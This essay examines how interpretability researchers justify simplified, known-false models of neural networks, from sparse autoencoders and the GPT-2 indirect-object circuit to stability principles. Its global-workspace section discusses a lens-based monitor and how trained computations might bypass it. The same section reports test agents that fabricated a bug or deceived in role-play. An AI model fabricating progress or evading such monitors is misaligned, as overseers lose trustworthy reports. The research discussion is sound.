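# Justifying simplified, known-false models of neural network internals by the stability of their predictions

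## What simplified models of a network get wrong

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. Training, not an engineer, sets the millions or billions of numbers (parameters) that make up such a network, and reading them would explain nothing to a person. Researchers therefore use simplified models, which are descriptions of the internals that are much simpler than the network and that researchers know don't match it exactly. From these descriptions they draw conclusions about the network itself, for instance that it will fail on a certain kind of input, or that removing a certain part would change its answer. Whether such conclusions are justified depends first on what the description gets wrong, which differs between kinds of simplified model.

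### Inside a network

Most of this research concerns networks that predict text. Such a network reads a passage as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is one such network. It has 124 million parameters in 12 layers, which is tiny by present standards.

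A network's activations are the numbers it computes on a particular input. For each token, GPT-2 small keeps a running list of 768 activations, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. This list can be treated as a point in a 768-dimensional activation space. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of the 768 numbers, and a point's position along it is a single number.

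Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) write to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions in the text by giving each earlier position a weight (it "attends" to some more than to others) and copying over a transformed version of the information there. MLPs work on each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all.

Watching activations shows only what varies together. To find out what depends on what, researchers intervene by setting an internal value by hand, letting the rest of the network run, and seeing how the output changes. They may knock out a component by replacing its output with zero or an average, patch in its output from a different text, or push the activations along a chosen direction (steering).

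### Directions and replacement networks

The most common simplified model treats each feature as a single direction in the network's activations. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in Arabic. In this model, the activations move along a feature's direction when the feature is present, and move farther when it is strongly present. When several features are present, their effects add up. The model is wrong to restrict every feature to one dimension, because some, such as the days of the week, occupy at least two.

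Researchers rarely know in advance which directions to look for. A network also seems to hold more features than its activation space has dimensions, which is possible if only a few are active at any time. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network with two layers. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give the standard form. The first layer multiplies an activation vector $x$ by a matrix $E$ and sets negative results to zero (the operation ReLU), which yields a much longer list of numbers. The second layer multiplies that list by a matrix $D$ to rebuild $x$. Training looks for the $E$ and $D$ that minimize, summed over many activations,

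$$\lVert x - D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)\rVert_0 .$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each nonzero entry in the long list. In practice, researchers replace this count with a smoother penalty that can be differentiated during training. Each column of $D$ is a candidate feature direction, and researchers name it after the texts that activate it most.

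Replacing a network's real activations with the ones a sparse autoencoder rebuilds produces a replacement network, part of which is more interpretable than the original. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to produce the next layer's activations instead of its own input, so it replaces part of the computation itself. These models are false because the rebuilt activations differ from the real ones, and the difference can make the network perform much worse. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that inserting a sparse autoencoder with 16 million directions into GPT-4 made its text prediction as poor as that of a network trained with a tenth of the computing power. In GPT-2 small, performance dropped by 10% with autoencoders trained on data from the task at hand and by 40% with autoencoders trained on general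 text. Much of the error's size and direction can be predicted from the original activations with a linear formula, so the autoencoder is missing something systematic. Some replacement networks keep the difference between the real and rebuilt activations as a separate error term.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

A circuit is a simplified model that keeps only the components and connections of a network that, on the researcher's account, carry out one behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described the circuit by which GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects, which has become a standard test case. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object; "John" is the subject and has occurred twice. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates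 with random names, places and objects, and scored the network by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the subject. Across 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the correct name had a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time.

To find the responsible heads, they worked backwards from the logits. They replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along chosen paths through the network, and measured how much the logit difference changed. They first found the heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on. They found 26 heads in seven classes.

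| Class of head | Number | Role in the sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At "went", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition by way of the record at "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the end of the sentence, pick up the signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
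| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are gone |

To test how well the circuit describes the network, Wang and colleagues ran it alone by fixing the heads outside it at their average output over sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full network's, so it kept 87% of the performance.

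The remaining 13% is the mildest sign that the omitted components still contribute. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running when they tested the circuit. The network still performs well after losing any one MLP beyond the first layer, but it cannot do the task at all after losing all of those later MLPs. Surprisingly, when the researchers knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. To look for more such gaps, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole network and compared the results. The discrepancies were small when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes, but a search for the worst heads to remove found discrepancies of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference.

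The boundary of a circuit is also partly a matter of choice. Wang and colleagues used a cut-off they call arbitrary to decide which backup heads to include, and the circuit has 28 heads in an abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the ICLR website but 26 in the later text. Circuits can also change with the data sample and the method of analysis.

Wang and colleagues simplify the circuit further into a three-step algorithm: find all the names in the sentence, remove any that occur more than once, and output the one that remains. This describes GPT-2 small correctly on most inputs but fails on others. Suppose John and Mary go to the store, an added sentence says that Mary has a good day, and John then gives some milk to a person whose name the network must supply. Both names now occur twice, so the algorithm removes both and has nothing to output. The network still ranks "Mary" above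 "John" about 77% of the time, though with a much smaller logit difference of 1.23. When the added sentence repeats "John" instead, the network ranks the wrong name higher in only 0.4% of cases, so the extra length does not explain the drop.

The algorithm also leaves out the object that changes hands, although the object affects how often the network succeeds. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts with eight different objects. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255. They counted any continuation other than the right name as a failure, which is stricter than checking whether the network prefers the right name to the other one. That probably explains most of the gap between their overall accuracy of 79.7% and the 99.3% in the original study.

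### Omission, idealization and error

These shortcomings differ in kind, and philosophers of science have terms for the differences. An abstraction leaves out detail but asserts nothing false. For example, Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the first "John". They could not say exactly how the network encodes that position, though they expected it to be mostly relative to the second "John". The statement that the heads carry positional information is an abstraction, because more detail would add to it without contradicting it.

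An idealization is a deliberately false assumption that makes a description manageable. Fixing the outside heads at their average is one example. It treats them as if they carried no information about which name occurs twice, even though Wang and colleagues had already seen from the backup heads alone that a head with no apparent role can easily acquire one.

A plain error is a falsehood that nobody chose. Moghadasi and Ghaderi report one from their own work. Among the 24,576 features of a published sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small, one was about 56 times as active on failed prompts as on successful ones, and its published label was "cryptographic keys". It seemed that the word "keys" called up the wrong concept, which then interfered with the search for the name. If so, removing the feature from the activations should have raised accuracy on the "keys" prompts. Instead, accuracy fell from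 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. They tested only one feature at one layer, so the same information might still reduce accuracy in another way, but their explanation as first written was wrong.

Whether a simplification is an idealization or an error depends on the researcher's attitude as much as on the network. A deliberate simplification becomes an error once somebody takes it literally. Researchers have used the claim that features are directions both as a deliberate simplification and as a literal description.

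### The linear representation hypothesis

The claim is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its present popularity to work by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, who stated in 2022 that, roughly, networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Two new papers used the term that year, and 447 did in 2025. Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out in 2024 that the claim can be read in two ways. The weak reading is that networks represent some of the features they use as directions, and the strong reading is that they represent all of them that way.

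There is considerable evidence for the weak form. Lee and colleagues describe a study of a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations along fixed directions, could distinguish black squares from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the task was to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's. The network did represent the board linearly, but in terms the researchers had not initially considered. Steering, which changes activations instead of only reading them, provides further evidence. Strengthening one direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet made the model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge.

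The strong form has not held up. The best-known counterexample is the set of weekdays, which Engels and colleagues found arranged in calendar order around a circle in GPT-2 and in the larger Mistral 7B. Although a circle lies in a plane, it can't be split into two ordinary features, one for each axis, under the test that Engels and colleagues set out. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation and shift of the coordinates splits it into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that are either statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, like the labels for different breeds of dog. A circle meets neither condition, because its two coordinates are active together and knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. Real data meet these conditions only approximately, so Engels and colleagues measured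 how closely the weekday points could meet them, and found the points less reducible than typical groups of autoencoder directions. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B supported the view that these networks use the circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day falls two days after Monday.

Researchers have since found other shapes. The survey by Lee and colleagues includes concentric, onion-like layers for token position in a recurrent network and spirals for the numbers in two-digit sums. Defenders of the hypothesis can weaken it to allow for such shapes. Engels and colleagues themselves regard the weekday circle as linear in the looser sense that it lies in a flat subspace of few dimensions, though this drops the claim that a single direction represents it.

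The circle, which had corrected the one-dimensional model, was itself an idealization. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether positions between the weekdays mean anything. They drew a smooth ring through the seven average activations in Llama-3.1-8B and steered around it in equal steps at an early layer. The network's behaviour hardly changed near each weekday but changed abruptly between weekdays. Engels and colleagues had reported that early hours shift a day's position towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as if the ring tracked time continuously. Gupta and colleagues saw the shift too, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Moving along the ring scarcely altered the hour that the network predicted, while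 an equally strong push off the ring altered it by one to two hours. Steering at a late layer did give smoother changes, so the result depends somewhat on the layer. Still, seven separate states fit the evidence better than a continuous ring.

Smith objected to the strong form because it assumes that a network must hold everything it knows as explicit items that one could in principle read off. This objection does not depend on odd shapes. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he contrasted explicit storage with tacit representation, in which a system behaves in accordance with a rule because of how its parts are arranged, and no part stands for the rule. Some knowledge has to be tacit to avoid an infinite regress. A chess player who consults an inner statement of how knights move needs further machinery to apply it, and that machinery cannot itself consist entirely of consulted statements.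 Smith's main illustration is the chess program AlphaZero, which may prefer one move to another because a search through many continuations favoured it. A variable holds the preference, but the reasons for it may not be stored in any variable. If text-predicting networks work like this even in part, a complete catalogue of their directions would not fully describe them.

AlphaZero is an imperfect example because its programmers wrote the search procedure that runs around the network, and Smith said he would be surprised to find a literal tree search in the weights of a text-predicting network. The example shows that knowledge can be tacit, but not how much of it is. This is also hard to settle by experiment, because present methods cannot easily distinguish a network that has no direction for something from one whose directions stand for things that people have no words for.

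Smith accepted the weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are linear, as well supported. Lee and colleagues are less comfortable with it because no finding could count against it, since a defender can reply that any feature found not to be linear was not one of the "some". They also show how many papers cite the hypothesis to justify a linear method without testing it for the features and layers at issue. Evidence from one setting may not carry over to another. For example, one set of word representations solved 75% of analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

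Their remedy is to make the claim local. One fixes a network $M$, a place $l$ inside it, a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$, and a feature $f$ with a correct value $y_f(x)$ for each input $x$. The network represents $f$ linearly at $l$ if there are a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell_f\big(W\,\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x)+b,\; y_f(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon ,$$

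where $\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x)$ is the activation vector at $l$, $\ell_f$ measures the error of the linear reading and $\varepsilon$ is the error one is prepared to tolerate. The definition is more permissive than it may look. Seven linear scores, one for each day, with the highest score winning, can tell apart seven points around a circle, so the identity of the weekday passes the test even though no single direction carries it.

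Passing this test shows only that the information can be read from the representation. To show that the network uses it, Lee and colleagues also require that changing the representation changes the output to match. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* that a later layer can map two neatly separated groups of activations onto the same output, so the network may not use a distinction that can be read from its activations. They propose looking for directions instead in quantities computed from how the output of a part of the network responds to its input.

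In this local form, the hypothesis becomes many small claims, each of which an experiment could refute. The definition does not specify how large $\varepsilon$ may be, and nothing in the network determines it. A linear reading that is wrong one time in twenty may be good enough for sorting texts by topic but useless for catching a rare failure.

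## Saying what the model is for, and why a false one may serve

How much error is tolerable in a simplified model depends on what the model is for, so the first step in justifying one is to state its purpose. Researchers may want to predict what a network will do on untried inputs, to intervene on it knowing what will change, or to explain why it behaves as it does. They may also want assurance, meaning good grounds to believe that the network will not do some particular harmful thing. A model that gives the right outputs through a mechanism the network doesn't use is good enough for prediction but a poor guide to where to intervene. A model that accounts for nine-tenths of a network's behaviour may explain it well and still offer no assurance, because the harmful behaviour may lie in the other tenth.

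### One circuit, two purposes

A false model of a circuit can be adequate for one purpose and inadequate for another. Suppose a researcher simplifies the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small by leaving out the eight backup name movers and treating the three ordinary name movers as the only heads that can copy the right name to the output. This loses little if the purpose is to explain how the network completes an ordinary sentence, since the backup heads do little of the copying while the name movers are working. But the simplified circuit is badly wrong for predicting what happens when someone removes the name movers. A researcher relying on it would expect the network's preference for the right name to largely disappear, but the backup heads preserve nearly all of it.

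In *SIDEs*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan (2024) contrasts two deliberately false assumptions. The first comes from the Dutch health institute RIVM's model of how nitrogen pollution spreads. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much farther. This put too much of the blame on farms and too little on highways, and the modellers later had to remove the assumption. The second is the ideal gas law's assumption that gas particles do not interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. The nitrogen assumption was unacceptable because it distorted the comparison between farms and roads, which was what people wanted to know.

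### Usefulness and full understanding

Researchers disagree about whether usefulness is enough. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, the attempt to work out a network's full mechanism. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. It measures progress on proxy tasks, which can be scored today and stand in for the problem researchers ultimately care about. It also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the network or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail. The team still sees a place for exploratory research, but advises researchers to limit the time spent on it and to check the results on a proxy task.

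In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave the example of Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognizes that someone is testing it. Simple steering had proved more effective there than complex methods. Steering treats features as directions. It can work even if some features aren't directions, as long as pushing the model's activations along the chosen direction has the intended effect.

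Descriptions of network internals have also helped engineers. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, credits the discovery of induction heads with improving another family of text-processing networks. Such successes are weaker evidence that a description is accurate, because a partly wrong theory can still suggest a good design.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older aim of fully understanding how networks work. He points to progress towards circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful. He accepts that less ambitious approaches may pay off sooner, but argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is happening. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that the most important discoveries rarely come with a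 plan for their use. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories.

For Gao, a false model is a step toward a better one, whereas on the pragmatic view it can be the final result. The pragmatic standard is limited because a proxy task tests a simplified model only under the conditions of the task. If the model passes, researchers still don't know which of its false assumptions would cause trouble on other inputs or in another network. With full understanding, they would know, but nobody has that for a large network, and people will have to make decisions about such networks without it.

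### Explanation methods as idealized models

Philosophers have asked whether a model known to be false can provide understanding. They have mostly discussed methods that relate a network's output to its input without describing what happens in between. The usual example is LIME, which explains a single decision, such as a refused loan, by slightly altering the applicant's data, recording how the output changes, and fitting a linear formula to the results. The weights in the formula indicate which items, such as income or debt, mattered most. The philosophers' arguments also apply to circuits and features, because these are simplified models of the network too.

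Critics call this rationalization. Will Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, reconstructs their argument as follows. LIME's formula computes a different function from the network's and sometimes gives different answers. A model that differs from the network in both ways probably does not provide much understanding of it, so LIME does not provide much understanding of the network.

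Fleisher accepts the claims about LIME. He even thinks the different answers are unavoidable, because a simple formula that matched the network perfectly would make the network unnecessary. But he rejects the general claim about understanding, since accepted scientific models differ from their targets in the same two ways. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles never interact, and under some conditions it gives the wrong pressure, but a student who learns it plausibly understands gases better.

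Fleisher gives three signs that a misrepresentation is an idealization and not a mere distortion. It makes the model simple enough to grasp. It marks some factor as unimportant by giving it an obviously false value, such as zero. And it isolates one causal pattern by leaving out others, which may be real. He takes his example of isolation from the philosopher Angela Potochnik. Vampire bats feed companions that have failed to find blood, and biologists explain this with a repeated game between two players in which returning favours is beneficial in the long run. The model assumes that the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Neither is true of bats, but the assumptions remove the effects of chance that would obscure the advantage of reciprocity.

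Fleisher finds all three signs in LIME. The formula is simple, and it gives unimportant items no weight. It also leaves out drastic changes to an applicant's data, which isolates the small changes an applicant could realistically make.

But a bad model can show the same signs. It can be simple, give no weight to something that matters and isolate a pattern that isn't there. Fleisher agrees that the signs are fallible and that a model also needs the usual support, such as accurate predictions. He also concedes that LIME and rival methods often disagree about the same decision, and that adversaries can fool some of them. His argument therefore removes a general objection to false models but doesn't show that any particular one is good. The comparison with gases is also too favorable to LIME in one respect, because physicists know when the ideal gas law breaks down, whereas researchers seldom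 know when a simplified model of a network does.

Sullivan proposes a procedure for telling successful idealizations from deceptive ones. It starts with the purpose of the explanation. The researcher then identifies an established practice of idealization that suits this purpose, works out what that practice values, and turns those values into a rule that an experiment can check. Recipients of the explanation must be able to see what it is for and that it is idealized. A method fails if any of these steps fails or if the steps do not fit together.

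To illustrate, she uses an account by the philosopher Michael Strevens, on which a model may distort only those factors that make no difference to the outcome. Let $b$ be the original network and $e$ the simplified model. One possible rule, which Sullivan calls *map*, requires the two to give the same output for every input $x$:

$$\forall x:\quad b(x) = e(x).$$

Another, *elimination*, concerns the set $I_e$ of input variables that the simplified model treats as irrelevant. If $X$ is the set of all the variables, removing any subset $Y$ of the irrelevant ones must leave the network's decision unchanged:

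$$\forall Y \subset I_e:\quad b(X - Y) = b(X).$$

A weaker version of either rule requires only that it hold with a probability above some threshold $t$.

A simplified model could satisfy *map* and still be wrong about the reasons for every decision, because *map* compares only outputs. *Elimination* concerns reasons, but researchers must check it separately for each decision. LIME fails the strict form of *map*. In one comparison of explanation methods, the best method agreed with the original network in nearly 85% of cases, and LIME often did worse. Sullivan knew of no direct experimental test of *elimination*, but other researchers had built classifiers whose most important input did not appear in LIME's explanations, which suggests that LIME can fail this rule too.

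The second rule can also apply to a circuit if $X$ stands for the network's components instead of its input variables. Wang and colleagues did one such test when they ran the indirect-object circuit alone. But the rule covers every subset of the 118 heads outside the circuit, and there are about $3 \times 10^{35}$ of these, too many to test. Whether the circuit passes also depends on what counts as the same decision, which in turn depends on what the researcher wants the circuit for. The circuit fails if the logit difference must stay the same, but it might pass if it only has to prefer the same name.

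Sullivan's clearest case of a conflict between purposes involves counterfactual explanations, which identify a small change that would have reversed a decision. A bank might tell an applicant that the network would have approved her loan if her debt had been lower. An explanation meant for understanding the network may ignore how debt, income and savings affect one another in real life, especially if the network ignores this too. Ignoring it is a serious error when advising the applicant, since paying off the debt might use up savings that also count in her favour. Advice may leave out the main reason for the refusal if she cannot change it, as with her race, but the same omission in an explanation of the decision would conceal discrimination.

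### Whether the false parts explain

Strevens's account is part of a longer dispute about whether explanations have to be true. On his view, the gas law explains because its false assumption concerns something that makes no difference under the relevant conditions. A competent reader doesn't take the assumption literally, but learns from it that interactions are unimportant under those conditions, which is true. Christopher Pincock reached a similar conclusion in *A Defense of Truth as a Necessary Condition on Scientific Explanation* (2021). He argued that scientists often use statements they believe false for purposes other than describing the target, such as specifying what they want to explain, so the explanation itself can be wholly true.

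Kareem Khalifa and Sullivan argued in 2019 that philosophers had greatly overrated what falsehoods contribute to understanding. Physicists can correct the ideal gas law for interactions between molecules by adding a series of terms, which contribute almost nothing under the conditions where the law works. A physicist can therefore learn from the more accurate equation that interactions are negligible, without assuming that they do not exist, so the false assumption is mainly a convenience.

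The bat model is harder to accommodate. A finite population and sexual reproduction do affect how traits spread, but biologists leave them out because they would obscure the effect being studied. Potochnik concludes that an idealization can misrepresent real causes and still contribute to understanding.

When a researcher replaces a false assumption in a model of a network with a realistic one, the outcome to be explained should still follow if Strevens is right, but it may shift if Potochnik is right, as long as the pattern of interest remains recognizable. Both views require the researcher to know which parts of the simplified model the conclusion relies on, and to have grounds for believing those parts.

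Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi set a stricter standard for mechanistic interpretability in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They require explanations to concern the network itself, refer to things that exist in it, trace causes through its mechanism, and be falsifiable. They count an explanation as faithful only if it matches the network's intermediate computations as well as its final output. LIME's formula cannot meet this standard because it has no intermediate steps to compare. The weak form of the linear representation hypothesis cannot meet it either, because it is unfalsifiable.

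Fleisher, by contrast, holds that an explanation can provide understanding even if it doesn't follow a procedure similar to the network's. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different purposes. An applicant who wants to know whether her debt counted against her doesn't need to know the network's intermediate steps, but an engineer who is about to remove a component does.

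### A global workspace in Claude

A recent study from Anthropic shows how researchers can use a model without believing all of it. According to global workspace theory, the brain consists of many specialized processors working in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read from. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, argue that networks such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 contain a small set of representations with a similar function. They take no position on whether the networks have experiences.

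To find these representations, they looked for directions that dispose the network to say a particular word. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. They calculated how a tiny change there affects the final layer at the same and later positions $t'$, and averaged the result over positions and a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

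The Jacobian lens multiplies a set of activations by the matrix $J_\ell$, then applies the network's own final step for producing logits. The result is a ranked list of the words that the activations would, on average, make the network more likely to say, now or later. The J-space is the set of activations that a few of the corresponding word directions can jointly produce. The lens is an idealization because it replaces all the later layers, which are not linear, with one linear map that is the same for every text.

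When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude answered that the passage was in French. When asked what currency the country used before the euro, it said the franc. But it kept writing in Spanish when asked only to continue the text. The J-space therefore seems to matter for questions that require flexible reasoning but not for routine text production.

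Gurnee and colleagues call the theory "a useful comparison point" and list ways it does not fit the network. The network has no clearly separate processors. Information passes through its layers once for each token, whereas in the brain it circulates in loops. They are also unsure whether representations compete for entry to the J-space as sharply as they are thought to in the brain. The J-space is only a first approximation to whatever workspace the network has. The basic lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. It can detect "spider" and "legs" in the same activations, but not how the network relates them.

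They recommend the lens for flagging transcripts that a person should review, because it takes little compute and its output is readable. They do not claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch a harmful plan. Well-practised computations can bypass it, and a harmful behaviour that training had reinforced often enough might do the same. Missing such cases is acceptable when the lens is used to find some problems, but not when it is used to show that there are none.

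The workspace model also led them to a surprising prediction. If a network reasons silently with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say when asked to reflect should change its behaviour even when nobody asks. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to respond with ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task, then tested it without interruptions. In one test, an agent that had failed to find a software bug and fabricated one had to summarize its progress. Training lowered the average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for words related to ethics and reflection from the trained network raised the score to 0.22, while removing them from the original network made no difference. In a test involving deceptive role-play, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, but removing the directions raised it only to 0.23,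 so part of the improvement probably had another cause.

This is good evidence for one part of the workspace model, the claim that silent reasoning uses representations of sayable words. It does little to support the rest of the comparison with the brain, because the prediction does not depend on separate processors, loops or competition.

Outside experts divided the claims in much the same way. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, welcomed the findings but wrote that the sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace that they expect in a brain "remains to be fully demonstrated". They also noted that the J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, though many of these overlap, while human working memory is usually thought to hold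 three or four items. Nanda, who commented separately, was persuaded that networks have a kind of working memory and that the lens gives approximate access to it, and he reproduced the core results in another network, Qwen 3.6 27B. He expressed no strong opinion on whether this resembles a global workspace. He wrote that the idea seemed to have produced useful predictions, but that it is easy to read too much into an analysis made after the results are in.

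### Specific models and "something weirder"

Gurnee and colleagues could test their model on existing networks. Safety researchers often have to reason about AI systems that don't exist yet, so they can't test their models in the same way. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues that they should use specific models anyway (*In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models*, 2022). Future AIs may run explicit search internally, considering possible actions and selecting the one that best serves a goal, or they may do something weirder and more complicated. Hubinger would bet on the weirder option every time. But it is likelier only because it covers everything except explicit search, and that breadth keeps it from giving definite predictions. A specific model does give them, and they may be accurate even if the model is literally false, provided it bears some plausible relation to reality.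 When people call explicit search unlikely, Hubinger usually asks them for a better specific model. He also puts more trust in a prediction that several independent models share.

Chris Olah and colleagues had already defended bold claims in *Zoom In* (2020), an influential early statement of the circuits approach. They proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions, that features connect to form circuits, and that similar features and circuits recur in different networks. They compared these proposals to Theodor Schwann's 1839 cell theory. Two of his claims have lasted, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was wrong. Olah and colleagues saw value in stating a strong version of what one believes, even if it may turn out false. This justifies proposing a bold claim so that others can test it. Hubinger needs a stronger justification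 because he wants to draw conclusions from models he already expects to be wrong.

John Wentworth, another safety researcher, replied that Hubinger had it exactly wrong. He had gone into biology expecting living systems to be a mess and had found them far less messy. Many people had likewise expected neural networks to lack the interpretable structure that Olah and others went on to find. Wentworth acknowledged that the simple structure of a complex system often differs from what people guessed beforehand. Hubinger agreed that "messy" was perhaps the wrong word and changed his text to "weirder". Another commenter doubted that the evidence from networks was as strong as Wentworth claimed, arguing that the early successes were evidence against networks being completely uninterpretable or extremely easy to interpret, but left most possibilities in between open. Even if Wentworth is right and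 a simple, true description exists, researchers may not be using it yet. They would then still need a reason to trust the predictions of the false one they have.

The last commenter on *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models* argued that a false model is helpful only if its predictions do not vary much with its details. The commenter thought that explicit search meets this condition, because many other plausible mechanisms would also make an AI act as if it were pursuing goals. Training requires the AI to accomplish an objective, which leaves few ways for it to behave. Forecasts about the far future have no such constraint. Suppositions that a human-built superintelligence, an alien one, or evolutionary forces will control the future may each sound plausible, but they lead to very different forecasts. Hubinger agreed with the comment.

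Elementary probability shows how much depends on this condition. For a specific model $M$ and a prediction $q$,

$$P(q) = P(M)\,P(q \mid M) + P(\text{not } M)\,P(q \mid \text{not } M).$$

Suppose that $M$ implies $q$ but has only a 5% chance of being exactly right. The case where $M$ is exactly right then contributes only 0.05 to the probability of $q$. Any further confidence has to come from $P(q \mid \text{not } M)$, the probability that $q$ still holds if $M$ is false. Researchers can't work out that probability from $M$'s predictions alone. They have to examine the alternatives to $M$, especially those that resemble it but lack its false assumptions.

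## The stability condition for trusting a prediction

The French physicist Pierre Duhem (1861–1916) argued that physicists have to consider such near alternatives whenever they apply mathematics to the world. Samuel Fletcher's *The Principle of Stability* (2020) traces the argument to Duhem's *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*. Measurements are always somewhat vague, but a calculation needs exact numbers. If a thermometer accurate to 0.2°C shows 10°C, the temperature could just as well be 9.99°C or 10.01°C, so a physicist who enters 10 into an equation has picked one of many numbers that fit. The result is informative about the world only if the other numbers would have given practically the same result. Duhem therefore thought that proving one exact statement follows from another is no use to a physicist unless the physicist also proves that "the second proposition remains approximately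 exact when the first is only approximately true".

Duhem's example of a conclusion that fails this test came from the mathematician Jacques Hadamard. In 1898 Hadamard worked out the paths of a particle sliding without friction over a surface shaped somewhat like a bull's head, with horns and ears that stretch to infinity. The particle either stays within a bounded region forever or eventually goes off to infinity, and an arbitrarily small change in its starting position and velocity can turn one outcome into the other. Better instruments don't help, because any imperfect measurement leaves both outcomes possible. Duhem suspected that whether the planets will stay near the Sun forever might be unanswerable for the same reason. The conclusion that fails here is a yes or no, so a claim doesn't pass the test just because it is qualitative, as most conclusions in interpretability are.

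### Fletcher's principle

Fletcher turns Duhem's demand into a general principle. We may infer that a real thing has a property of its model only if that property is stable, meaning that all sufficiently similar models also have it.

Stability is necessary for trusting a model's prediction, but a stable prediction may still lack support, for instance because the model resembles the network too little. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, discusses a more permissive principle, which he attributes to Hans Reichenbach, that what follows in the ideal case follows approximately in a case that approximates it. Van Fraassen acknowledges that this can't hold for every conclusion. Hadamard's particle is a counterexample.

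The condition applies to one prediction at a time. In 1937 the mathematicians Andronov and Pontryagin introduced a notion of stability for whole models of changing systems, and early researchers in the field came to distrust any model if a small disturbance could alter its qualitative behaviour. John Guckenheimer and Philip Holmes criticized this "stability dogma" in 1983 and proposed that researchers keep such models but rely only on the properties that survive disturbance. Likewise, the circuit for indirect object identification can support a conclusion about an ordinary sentence without being accurate in every respect.

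The principle also limits only what people may infer, not what can exist. Hadamard's particle does one thing or the other, and Duhem suggested that astronomers might be unable to calculate the solar system's fate, not that it has none. The claim that a model is exactly right almost always fails the stability condition, because it is not true of the neighbouring models. Researchers who know their model is false lose nothing by this, since they don't claim that it is exactly right.

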